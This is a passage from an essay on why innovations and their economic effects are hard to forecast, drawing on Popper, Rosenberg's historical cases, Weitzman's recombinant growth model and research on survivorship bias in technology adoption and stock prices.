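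On this reading, Popper's argument refutes the claim that growth must end because no new industries are in sight. The argument is compatible with Robert Gordon's forecast of 1.2% productivity growth, because Gordon is giving an estimate and does not claim that a higher rate is impossible.

The damage to social science depends on what we expect from it. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, shares the positivists' view that prediction is important to the growth of scientific knowledge. If that standard is applied strictly, economists will struggle to establish lasting knowledge about any part of the economy that innovation keeps disrupting. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, requires only a rough prediction of how a social system will develop, with a certain probability. Lohse examines three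 arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, including one from chaos theory, and rejects them all.

One of Lohse's examples also helps show where Popper was right. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move when too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. The resulting pattern can't be deduced directly from the rules, but a computer can simulate the moves faster than real households make them, and Lohse counts this as a prediction. The same method would not give advance knowledge of a discovery, because a computer that simulated the next ten years of research in a week, in enough detail to produce the results, would have made the discoveries early.

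### Television and the falling cost curve

In Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, researchers call it "fundamentally impossible" to predict future innovations in goods and services. Television seems to be a counterexample. David Gordon notes that people at the start of the 20th century predicted it without knowing how to make a set. The French illustrator Albert Robida foresaw what the device would do even earlier, also without knowing how it would work. His novel *The Twentieth Century*, published in 1882 and set in 1952, features a kind of telephone with pictures and, according to Holbo, round-the-clock news channels.

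According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger's 1975 defence of social prediction emphasises the type of future knowledge involved. For example, television's function was predictable even though its mechanism was not, so Popper's argument does not rule out forecasts of what an invention will do.

A defender of Popper can reply that television was an easy case, because the telephone already carried sound over long distances and Robida only had to add pictures. Forecasters can name a function only if they have the concepts to describe it, and those concepts come from existing technology. Lists of visible opportunities are biased toward existing technology for the same reason. An assessment of Robida's foresight should also include his wrong guesses. In the novel, terrorists have sunk Russia beneath the sea, and Mormons have taken over England.

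A forecaster can know what an invention would do without knowing whether or when it will arrive. Jacob Levy, commenting on Holbo's post, observes that we know what cold fusion means although nobody knows how to do it. Logic does not rule out forecasts of arrival either, since a forecaster can give an invention a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 without contradiction. But the date depends on how much researchers still have to learn, which the forecaster doesn't know. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern describes old technology forecasts that were right about what would come but sometimes wrong by a decade about when. Dates are easier to predict once the science is finished and only engineering remains.

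Forecasters can use a falling cost curve to predict performance without choosing a technology. Suppose the price of a battery has fallen by 10% a year for 20 years and is now $100. If the trend continues, the price will be $59 in five years and $35 in ten. The forecast doesn't specify the battery's chemistry, and several competing designs could make it come true. Levy makes the same point about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers could expect the next doubling before they knew how to achieve it.

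Popper answered forecasts of this kind by distinguishing laws from trends, and warned that a trend could last for centuries and then change within a decade. The battery curve doesn't explain why a suitable method will turn up when the current one reaches its limit. This makes the forecast uncertain but not impossible, and the record of similar curves can help us judge how far to trust it.

### Forecasting the total

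A total can be easier to predict than its parts. A commenter on Holbo's post gives the example of lifespans in rich countries, which have followed almost exactly the path projected by the actuaries who planned American Social Security. Those actuaries did not know which drugs and operations would later extend people's lives. The commenter chose this one trend because it held, so it shows that such forecasts can succeed but not how often they do.

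*Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021) describes a toy universe in which somebody repeatedly draws a card, puts it back and reshuffles the deck. Nobody can predict the next card, but over 1,000 draws there will be about 250 hearts, and the number will fall between 223 and 277 about 95% of the time. We can predict this because we know what is in the deck and nobody changes it. A growth forecaster has to infer the range of possible innovations, and how likely each is, from past innovations, and that range may be growing.

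Forecasters who instead add up visible technologies can go wrong because of the ones they leave out. The economist John Quiggin, another commenter on Holbo's post, has studied with Simon Grant when people can legitimately reason as if they had thought of every relevant possibility. The possibilities they leave out must be statistically independent of those they list, and the consequences of the two must simply add together. An unforeseen invention can break both conditions, for instance by making a listed technology obsolete or far more valuable. Quiggin adds that people can't check these conditions without knowing about the possibilities they left out.

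Ćirković and Walker think the world as a whole is becoming less predictable as technology brings more of it under human influence. In 1945, astronomers could forecast the 1986 return of Halley's Comet with great confidence. A forecast made in 2020 for its 2061 return also looks 41 years ahead, but by then many more countries and companies may be able to push the comet off course. Ćirković and Walker don't measure how fast predictability is falling. If they are right, long-range growth forecasts need wider ranges than they used to, but their argument gives no reason to raise or lower the midpoint.

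## Why the economic effects of an invention are hard to foresee

The pessimists whom Pagano and Sbracia studied underrated technologies that already existed. Popper's argument can't explain that mistake, because nobody has to predict an invention that someone has already made. One explanation comes from the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that much of the uncertainty about an invention remains after engineers have shown that it works.

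Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who put innovation at the centre of the theory of capitalism, thought that the first entrepreneur to sell a new product resolved the big uncertainties and left the rest to "mere imitators". Rosenberg disagrees, citing surveys by the publisher McGraw-Hill in which companies spent around 80% of their research and development budgets on improving existing products. He names five sources of uncertainty that remain after the first sale. A new technology starts in a primitive form, and it may need other inventions or a new system around it. It may also find uses far from the problem its inventors had in mind, or meet needs that nobody has identified.

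### Primitive first versions

The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at once, which made it unreliable. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, did not believe computers had a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been right about machines like the ENIAC, but Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

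Suppose 20 organisations would pay $1 million for a computer, and 200,000 would pay $10,000. A market survey at the higher price would correctly estimate sales of $20 million. At the lower price, sales would be $2 billion. To foresee the larger market, a forecaster has to predict how far the price will fall and what people will buy at prices they have never seen.

Experts can also misjudge how well an invention will perform even when they know what it is for. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine could power an aircraft. It concluded that a turbine would be impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

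A forecaster can't assume that every clumsy prototype will improve this much, since most attempts at innovation fail. Early versions of the inventions that changed the world can look as unpromising as early versions of those that failed.

### Missing complementary innovations

Einstein worked out the science behind the laser in 1916, more than 40 years before anyone built one. In the 30 years after its invention, people used the laser to measure distances, repair detached retinas, cut cloth, play compact discs and print documents. Rosenberg thought its largest effect was on telecommunications.

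The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser, according to Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on it. They said that light waves "had never been of any importance to communications", so the invention had little to do with Bell's business.

The lawyers were right at the time, because a laser was of little use for telephone calls without optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries light over long distances. Fibre existed in the early 1960s, but it was too crude for telephones, and its first significant use was in instruments for looking inside the digestive tract. Engineers took years to appreciate its advantages, which include freedom from electromagnetic interference and an enormous capacity for carrying signals. An otherwise excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry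 did not discuss optical fibre at all.

In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000. The cables that companies were laying in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million, almost 11,000 times as many as the best cable in 1966.

To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to know about optical fibre, expect it to improve enormously, and think of combining it with the laser. If they had given each of those an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three would have been under 3%, so a low forecast would have been reasonable. Refusing to apply for the patent was less reasonable, because an application costs little and a 3% chance of transforming the telephone business is worth a great deal.

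An invention may need a part that comes from an unrelated industry. In the early 1930s, aircraft designers knew that retractable wheels would reduce drag, but the hydraulic cylinders that raised and lowered them had leather seals that leaked. According to the Boston Fed, the solution was the rubber O-ring, which the inventor Niels Christensen had perfected while working on car brakes. A survey of aviation research would not have found it before aircraft makers adopted it in 1940.

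Later inventions can also make an earlier one less valuable. Communication satellites seemed to have excellent prospects until fibre-optic cables took over much of their expected market in the 1980s. Established technologies may also improve in response to new competition. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the arrival of the iron steamship, including machinery that cut crews by two-thirds. Rosenberg's analysis therefore gives reasons to expect large overestimates as well as large underestimates.

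### The need for a whole new system

People tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they expected railways to feed traffic into the canals from places where the ground was unsuitable for digging. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy".

Factory owners first thought of the electric motor in much the same way. In the steam-powered factories described in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were running.

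Electrification changed this arrangement in three stages:

1. From the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This was called group drive.
3. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, known as unit drive, and removed the shafts altogether.

With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been.

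Salesmen told factory owners that electricity would cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so halving it would have reduced total costs by 1.5% at most. The larger gain came from reorganising the factory. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Such reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, but later evidence is consistent with them. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that productivity rose at those that electrified relative to those that did not.

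American factories took decades to switch to electric power. Rosenberg writes that 25% of them used it in 1910 and 75% used it 20 years later. These percentages are probably shares of power capacity, not of factories, since Devine gives very similar figures for the capacity that drove machinery. Electric motors provided less than 5% of that capacity in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

National productivity figures show the same delay. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity may have been that cause, but mass immigration from Europe had also ended and wages had risen sharply, which gave employers a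 reason to use labour more efficiently.

Rosenberg attributes much of the delay to the time firms needed to redesign factories and learn how to run them. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) offers a simpler explanation, that electricity was not yet worth buying in most places. It compares industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the heavy users were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 their productivity had grown about 10% more, relative to light users, than it had elsewhere. Firms near cheap power also reorganised their workforces within ten years. If learning had been the main obstacle, these changes should have taken longer.

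### Uses far from the original problem

Engineers in 18th-century Britain developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Improvements then let it drive textile mills and ironworks. In the early 19th century it began to power railways and ships, and before the Civil War Americans used it mainly for transport, not manufacturing. Later in the century it generated electricity, which brought power to many places where a steam engine could not be installed. Steam turbines eventually replaced it in power stations, and electric motors did so in factories.

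Each new use of the steam engine depended on earlier improvements. Engines in use before James Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). Watt's engine, patented in 1769, burned 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines in the middle of the 19th century burned 5, and the best engines of the early 20th century burned 2. An engine that burned 30 pounds was practical at a coal mine, but a ship using one would have had to carry so much coal that it had little room for cargo.

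These improvements came slowly. In 1830, more than 60 years after Watt's patent, Britain got only as much power from steam as from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. The first major railway, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened that year. By 1855 the capital invested in railways equaled 30% of annual GDP. According to Crafts, steam made its largest contribution to productivity growth in the third quarter of the 19th century.

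An economist in 1800 who predicted that steam would add very little to growth over the next 30 years would have been right. Even at its peak, steam added less to Britain's annual productivity growth than the 0.68 percentage points that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Failing to foresee the later uses of a great invention can make a forecast for the next century badly wrong but barely affect one for the next 20 years.

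Medicine provides quicker examples. Doctors first used beta blockers, a class of heart drug, for two conditions. They now prescribe them for more than 20, including high blood pressure and alcoholism, and discovered many of these uses only after the drugs had become common in cardiology.

### Needs that nobody has identified

Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected to sell it to shipping companies, newspapers and navies that wanted to send private messages where no wire could reach. Anyone could listen in, which looked like a defect. When someone proposed public broadcasting, the only regular use a future leader of the industry could think of was Sunday sermons.

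David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant to the United States with little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every home. He later led the broadcasting and electronics company RCA, and his view prevailed. So at least one person foresaw the use of radio that mattered most. But a forecaster at the time would have had to recognise that Sarnoff was right and that other enthusiasts with equally vivid ideas were wrong.

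The Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player, needed no new science. Batteries, magnetic tape and earphones already existed, but Sony's engineers had to redesign them to fit together. According to Rosenberg, the hard part was realising, as Akio Morita did, that people would want to listen to music while walking or jogging. The supersonic airliner Concorde, by contrast, flew superbly, but too few people needed it at the price, and it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

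### Why new ideas multiply the possibilities

The laser and optical fibre mattered most in combination. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this kind of pairing. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible pairs among *n* ideas is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

One hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. One more idea adds 100 pairs, one with each existing idea. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 gives 19,900 pairs, about four times as many.

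Most pairs of ideas are worthless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay explaining Weitzman's theory, gives the example of chicken ice cream. Suppose that 1% of pairs work and that researchers can combine each new idea with the others. The original 100 ideas produce 49 new ones. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks steady for a few rounds and then explodes, with 153 million untested pairs by the sixth round.

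In this model, judging the 101st idea means considering 100 pairings, of which about one will work. When the total reaches 1,000 ideas, the same idea has 999 possible pairings, 899 of them with ideas that did not exist when it appeared. A perfect assessment on the first day would therefore cover only a tenth of them.

This helps explain why individual inventions surprise people, but it doesn't show that growth will be fast. Weitzman mainly concludes that growth is limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not by a shortage of possibilities. If testing a pair cost $1 million, the entire American GDP of 2020 would pay for tests of only 21 million of the 153 million pairs available in the sixth round. From then on, growth depends on research spending, which a forecaster can estimate without knowing what the researchers will find.

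The share of pairs that work may also fall. In Weitzman's theory, growth can stop if combining ideas becomes difficult enough. Jones reaches a more hopeful result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* by assuming that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. As technology improves, better ideas become much harder to find. At a productivity level of 1, on an arbitrary scale, about one combination in six is an improvement, and at a level of 5, fewer than one in three million is. But the number of combinations also grows very quickly, and the two effects can balance to give steady growth. All these results depend on assumptions about how often combinations work, which nobody has measured for the whole economy.

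In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke down anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had used, and only 13% introduced a new group. Most of the new drugs were therefore unforeseen combinations of known parts. Chemistry has unusually clear building blocks, so these percentages may not apply to software or retailing.

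### Can anyone list the uses of a thing?

Weitzman's pairs can at least be counted. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (2014), written with Teppo Felin, Roger Koppl and Giuseppe Longo, the biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the stronger claim that nobody can list in advance all the uses of even a simple object. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop open a door or serve as the point of a fishing spear. Its other uses depend on the objects around it and on what people want, and both keep changing. If the list of uses has no end, nobody can assign a probability to each one.

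Kauffman and his co-authors are right that no list of uses can be complete. Nobody could have listed opening a tin of paint before tins of paint existed. But a growth forecaster needs only the uses that account for most of the economic effect, and these may be few. Pumping water, driving machinery, moving vehicles and generating electricity account for most of the steam engine's effect on the economy. "Driving machinery" includes thousands of specific uses that nobody had to name.

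Many of the famous failures also had little to do with incomplete lists, because people considered the right use but underestimated it. Bell's patent lawyers considered communications and dismissed it. Watson knew that people could buy computers, but expected few to do so. The transistor fits Kauffman's claim better, because the first report in *The New York Times* mentioned only hearing aids. But vacuum-tube computers already existed, so a reader who knew about them could have added computers to the list.

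Kauffman's later work shows that technological progress can follow an overall pattern even if nobody can foresee the particular inventions. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 model by Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues, in which people randomly combine the objects around them and keep whatever proves useful. In the model, technology advances slowly for a long time and then very quickly, whatever the inventions turn out to be. The model can't predict when or where the acceleration will begin, so it would be little help in forecasting the next 20 years.

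### Why obvious opportunities disappear

A list of visible opportunities may also be short because when many people can see an opportunity, somebody usually takes it. If a hotel would be profitable on a vacant site beside a new railway station, developers compete to buy the site. Either one of them soon builds the hotel, or the price of the land rises until little profit remains for the next buyer.

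Jerker Denrell, Christina Fang and Sidney Winter developed this idea in *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* (2003). They define a strategic opportunity as a case where the price of a resource doesn't reflect its most valuable use. Suppose all but one of the firms bidding for a patent think it is worth $10 million. Their bids will push the price close to that figure. If the remaining firm knows of a use worth $15 million, it can buy the patent for about $10 million and gain about $5 million. If its rivals knew of the use too, they would bid up the price and the gain would disappear. The best remaining opportunities are therefore likely to be ones most people don't recognise, and firms often find them through a mixture of effort and luck.

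In a 1968 lecture, Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about whole markets, describing competition as a discovery procedure, a way of finding out facts that nobody would otherwise know. Nobody would hold a race if everyone already knew who would win, and firms likewise compete because nobody knows beforehand which products people will want or which methods will be cheapest. Hayek accepted that we can't check the theory in the cases where it matters most, since we don't know what the competitors would have discovered. Rosenberg similarly concludes from history that technological progress needs people who disagree about the future and are free to act on their hunches, and that markets are also quick to abandon the ideas that fail.

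The length of a list of unexploited opportunities depends on how quickly people exploit them as well as on how many arise. Suppose entrepreneurs notice ten new opportunities a year and take a year to exploit each one. At any moment the list contains about ten. If they took five years, it would contain about 50, even though they still noticed ten a year. A short list may therefore mean that people exploit opportunities quickly, rather than that the economy is stagnant.

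The argument has limits, because prices can rise before output does. Investors may bid up shares in electricity companies years before factories buy more electricity. Once they have, the easy profit is gone, but nearly all the growth is still to come, and a forecaster can include it in a forecast.

Some opportunities also stay visible for decades because something stands in the way. Factory electrification was one of them. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers believed that nearly all large machine tools would eventually have their own motors, yet the productivity surge did not begin until after 1919. David and Wright identify several obstacles:

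- **Capital.** Owners had serviceable steam-powered factories and would have lost money by scrapping them early. Many waited until the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment in new plants.
- **Regulation.** Electricity companies could build large regional networks more easily once they had largely escaped control by town governments.
- **A complement.** Unit drive was far more attractive with cheap power from central stations, and the real price of that power fell substantially only after 1914–17.

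Steam power had followed a similar course. Cornish tin mines used efficient high-pressure engines in the early 19th century because coal was very expensive there. In textile mills, Crafts reports, such engines did not pay until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Hostility can also block an opportunity, as Mokyr points out in a comment on Rosenberg's paper. Angry neighbours burned down the workshops of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, and Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine.

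Obstacles like these distort any list of visible opportunities. Suppose that nine of the ten opportunities that appear each year take one year to exploit, while the tenth takes 20. The list will then contain about nine quick opportunities and 20 slow ones, so slow opportunities make up 69% of the list but only 10% of those that arise. This gives a more precise reason to doubt that the list is representative than the claim that people lack imagination. Forecasters can still use the list by asking what is delaying each opportunity. In 1905, for example, a forecaster who followed the price of electricity could have made a reasonable estimate of when factories would electrify.

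### What Rosenberg's cases can establish

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose cases that include many of the most important innovations of the 20th century. That choice is defensible if the question is how the most important innovations developed. But the economist Luc Soete, who also commented on the paper, suspected that the selection also favored surprising cases. Historians may write about certain technologies because their effects were unexpected.

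Cases chosen that way would suffer from selection bias, so readers could not tell from them whether experts had underrated a few major technologies or nearly all of them. Soete asked for a more rigorous and complete list of major technologies of the past two centuries that clearly stated when and on what basis each one counted as major.

Even that list would leave out technologies that people expected to be important but that weren't. Rosenberg limits his study to technologies with significant economic consequences, so he mentions disappointments such as Concorde only in passing. His cases show how competent people can miss a major effect of an invention they have in front of them. We can't tell from them how often this happens, or whether forecasters as a group expect too little from new technology.

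Soete also thought that uncertainty varied between fields. Drug research involved a lot of trial and error, whereas chip designers followed a fairly straightforward path towards smaller components. He had doubts about using electricity as a guide to computers, because the price of processing information had fallen faster than the price of electricity ever did. There was therefore little reason to assume that computers would take 40 years to raise productivity, as electricity had.

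## Survivorship bias in the history of innovation

Most histories of technology, like Rosenberg's cases, leave out the inventions that looked promising but came to nothing, because few people write about inventions that nobody used. Forecasters who rely on these stories of surprising successes therefore expect too much of the next promising technology. This is the opposite of the error caused by a short list of visible opportunities, which leads forecasters to expect too little.

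### Adoption as a filter

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe mathematically how an economy sorts new technologies. Their model has four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it would change the productivity of the whole economy. The gain is a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero, so a loss is as likely as a gain.
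2. Firms try the technology on a small scale. Adopting it everywhere at once would be a gamble with no expected gain, whereas a small trial costs nothing in the model and provides information.
3. Investors watch the results and revise their estimate of the gain.
4. Firms adopt the technology throughout the economy only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it survives on a small scale, as the airship has.

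The threshold is above zero because switching is expensive and the estimate may be wrong. In the paper's main example, the old technology yields about 12% a year on invested capital, and the possible gains from a new one have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Firms adopt a technology only if they expect it to add at least about 4 points. Roughly half a point covers the cost of switching, and the rest compensates for risk. About 2% of the 50,000 simulated technologies meet this threshold.

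The effect of this filter is easiest to see if the trial reveals the exact gain. Let the gains be percentages of output, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let firms adopt any technology that would add more than 1%. About 16% of candidates qualify. Their average gain follows from a standard formula:

average gain of adopted technologies = height of the bell curve at 1 / share of candidates above 1 = 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 1.5

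An economist who studied only the adopted technologies would conclude that a new technology raises output by 1.5%, although the average would be zero if firms adopted every candidate. The right forecast for the next candidate is 0.24%, because firms can decline to use a bad technology, and each rejected candidate counts as zero.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Gain needed for adoption | Share of candidates adopted | Average gain of adopted technologies | Average contribution per candidate |
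|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 16% | 1.5% | 0.24% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.05% |

The rarer adoption is, the more the successes overstate what a new candidate will add. The factor is about six with a threshold of 1% and 44 with a threshold of 2%. Technologies as important as electricity are very rare, so they are a poor guide to what a new candidate will do.

The bias does much less harm to forecasts of total growth. If 100 candidates appear in a century and firms adopt 16 of them, each adding 1.5% to output, output rises by about 24%. The growth statistics for that century already reflect the 84 candidates that added nothing, so economists can project the statistics forward without knowing about them. But if they expect 1.5% from each of ten new candidates, they will predict a gain of 15%, when the average outcome is 2.4%.

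For this reason, 150 years of American growth at about 2% a year is better evidence for the unforeseen-innovation argument than any number of stories about ridiculed inventors. That record is also subject to selection bias, since economists study the United States partly because it grew so steadily.

In the full model, investors learn much less from trials than in the simplified case. Eight years of results reduce the standard deviation of the possible gains only from 4 points to about 3.5. About 16 in 100 technologies would add more than 4 points, but firms adopt only 2 in 100. Most of the excellent technologies never spread because their trial results weren't convincing enough.

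### Why share prices look predictable in hindsight

Pástor and Veronesi built their model to explain why shares in companies that use a new technology often soar and then crash. Selection alone can make the rise look predictable. Suppose shares in each of 100 new technologies cost $100. Shares in two of the technologies rise to $300, while shares in the other 98 fall to about $96. The average is still $100, so investors paid a fair price. Someone who studies only the two winners sees that their share prices tripled and wonders why investors were so slow to notice them.

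Risk helps explain the crash. Good trial results raise the profits that investors expect, which pushes the share price up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everybody's wealth would then depend on it, so investors could no longer escape the risk by holding other shares. They demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which pushes the price down. In the model, expected profits matter more at first, and risk matters more as the decision on adoption approaches.

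So just before the decision, good news can lower the price and bad news can raise it. Investors don't know which is coming, so they have no reason to expect a crash. A historian who picks a technology because firms adopted it has picked a case where the news was good, so the price probably fell. On average across the simulated revolutions, the new firms' ratio of market value to book value rises at first and then falls for five years. But across all 50,000 simulations, including those without a revolution, investors earn the return they expected.

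### Railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American share prices during two technological revolutions. For the internet, they compared the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, with an index of shares on the older New York and American exchanges. NASDAQ quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. The other index rose and fell much less.

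The model also predicts a change in beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise or fall by 2% when the market moves by 1%. NASDAQ's beta rose from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002, as the model predicts if the internet was changing from a risk to a few companies into a risk to the whole economy. Three-year average TFP growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that by 2002 it had become certain that the internet would be adopted on a large scale.

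The success of railways looked far less certain at first than it does in retrospect. In the 1830s and 1840s, some critics doubted that trains could carry heavy freight cheaply, and others feared that sparks would set fire to buildings and fields. Canals and rivers still carried most American freight in the late 1840s. The American rail network then grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860.

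Railway shares followed roughly the predicted pattern. Their beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, they lost 58% of their value, while other shares lost 34%. The data are thin, since no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway companies. A banking panic also occurred in 1857, although share prices had started to fall before it.

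Both tests concern technologies that succeeded. A stronger test would include technologies that attracted investors but never spread, for which the model predicts an almost flat beta. The internet evidence is also partly circular, because Pástor and Veronesi infer the date of adoption from the same prices and betas they use to support the model. The railway evidence is less circular, because the bridges and track give a date that doesn't depend on the stock market.

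Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that their model does not explain why companies invested so heavily in the 1990s. Telephone companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused when the paper appeared. Irrational enthusiasm, which the model leaves out, may have contributed to both the spending and the share prices.

### Does the argument need the bubble?

The paper won a major finance prize in 2025, and Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* applies it to AI shares. But *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) argues that the original paper's mechanism is unlikely to explain bubbles.

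Their objection concerns the timing of adoption. In the version of the model that produces the crash, firms have one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. If the estimated gain is just below the threshold for adoption as the date approaches, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption at all to adoption on that date. The risk to the whole economy then jumps, and the share price falls.

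Real firms can choose when to adopt a technology. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version of their model with flexible timing and reported that it behaved much the same. Gutierrez and Ready reran that version with the original code and found that share prices rose steadily until adoption. Each piece of good news brings the expected adoption date a little closer, so risk rises gradually and never outweighs the higher expected profits.

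The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they report different quantities. For the flexible version, Pástor and Veronesi showed the ratio of market value to book value, which rises and falls. This ratio can fall while the price rises. If a company's market value grows from $300 million to $330 million while its book value grows from $100 million to $150 million, the ratio drops from 3 to 2.2 even though shareholders have made money.

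Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main assumptions, and none produced a bubble with flexible timing. To produce one, they had to assume very cautious investors, an exceptionally good technology, and profits so unstable that half of any unusual gain disappears within six months. They consider this combination implausible.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the mechanism's distinctive sign in the dot-com crash. If good news had burst the bubble, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Instead, at the NASDAQ companies with the highest prices relative to sales, profits and analysts' profit forecasts fell sharply along with share prices. They did not run a formal statistical test, because nobody can observe how likely investors thought adoption was. Still, falling profits are a simpler explanation for the crash than investors' fear that the internet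 would succeed.

Gutierrez and Ready weaken the claim that the dot-com crash was an illusion of hindsight, but not the selection argument. In both versions of the model, adoption follows a long run of results that were better than investors expected. A historian who studies only adopted technologies will therefore find higher returns than investors could have predicted, whether or not a crash follows. The 16% calculation doesn't use share prices, so this criticism doesn't affect it.

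Patent evidence also suggests that major technologies surprise investors. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2026), in *New Technology Sectoral Disruptions*, searched 70 years of patents for moments when innovation suddenly became highly correlated across several industries. Share prices and trading by company insiders indicate that these disruptions were unexpected and that their positive effect was permanent. This supports the argument that important innovations are unforeseen, at least for technologies that spread widely. The method leaves out inventions that never spread, so it can't show that new technologies usually do better than investors expect.

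### When failures disappear from the sample

Survivorship bias can also mislead people about how to innovate. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can look beneficial among surviving companies even if they have no effect on average performance.

Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn $10 million a year, and 100 bold ones back untested technologies. Half of the bold companies earn $50 million each, and the other half lose $30 million each and close. Both strategies earn an average of $10 million per company. A year later, an observer finds 100 cautious companies earning $10 million each and 50 bold ones earning $50 million each. Boldness seems to be worth an extra $40 million a year because the observer doesn't see the 50 bold companies that closed.

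Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces Denrell's idea to a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders persisted after early failures and won over sceptics. Denrell reflected that spectacular failure takes the same qualities, since a founder who gives up early or persuades nobody can't lose much money. Likewise, a determined inventor promoting a bad idea wastes more money than a timid one.

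Better records would solve only part of the problem. Denrell thinks people describe the same behaviour as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. Some people also see no reason to study failures. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at any failures, they replied that they were interested in success.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) measured how much leaving out failed companies can affect estimates of pioneers' success. Earlier studies had found that the first company to sell a new kind of product later held about 30% of the market, but they included only surviving companies. Golder and Tellis searched old magazines and books for the true pioneers of 36 products, including microwave ovens, safety razors and video games. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed. The average market share was 19% for the survivors and 10% for all pioneers.

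Survivorship bias therefore explains nine of the 20 points between the old estimate and the new one. Much of the rest may come from faulty memory. In one widely used database, 52% of companies described themselves as pioneers, and sometimes several of them sold the same product. People inside and outside a successful company may come to believe that it was first. Many people think Xerox pioneered office copiers, for example, but *Business Week* reported in 1959 that most of the about 30 manufacturers were already in the business when Xerox entered it.

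Golder and Tellis reduced this problem by using sources from the time. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and as the most firmly established company in its field. A modern reader would probably guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

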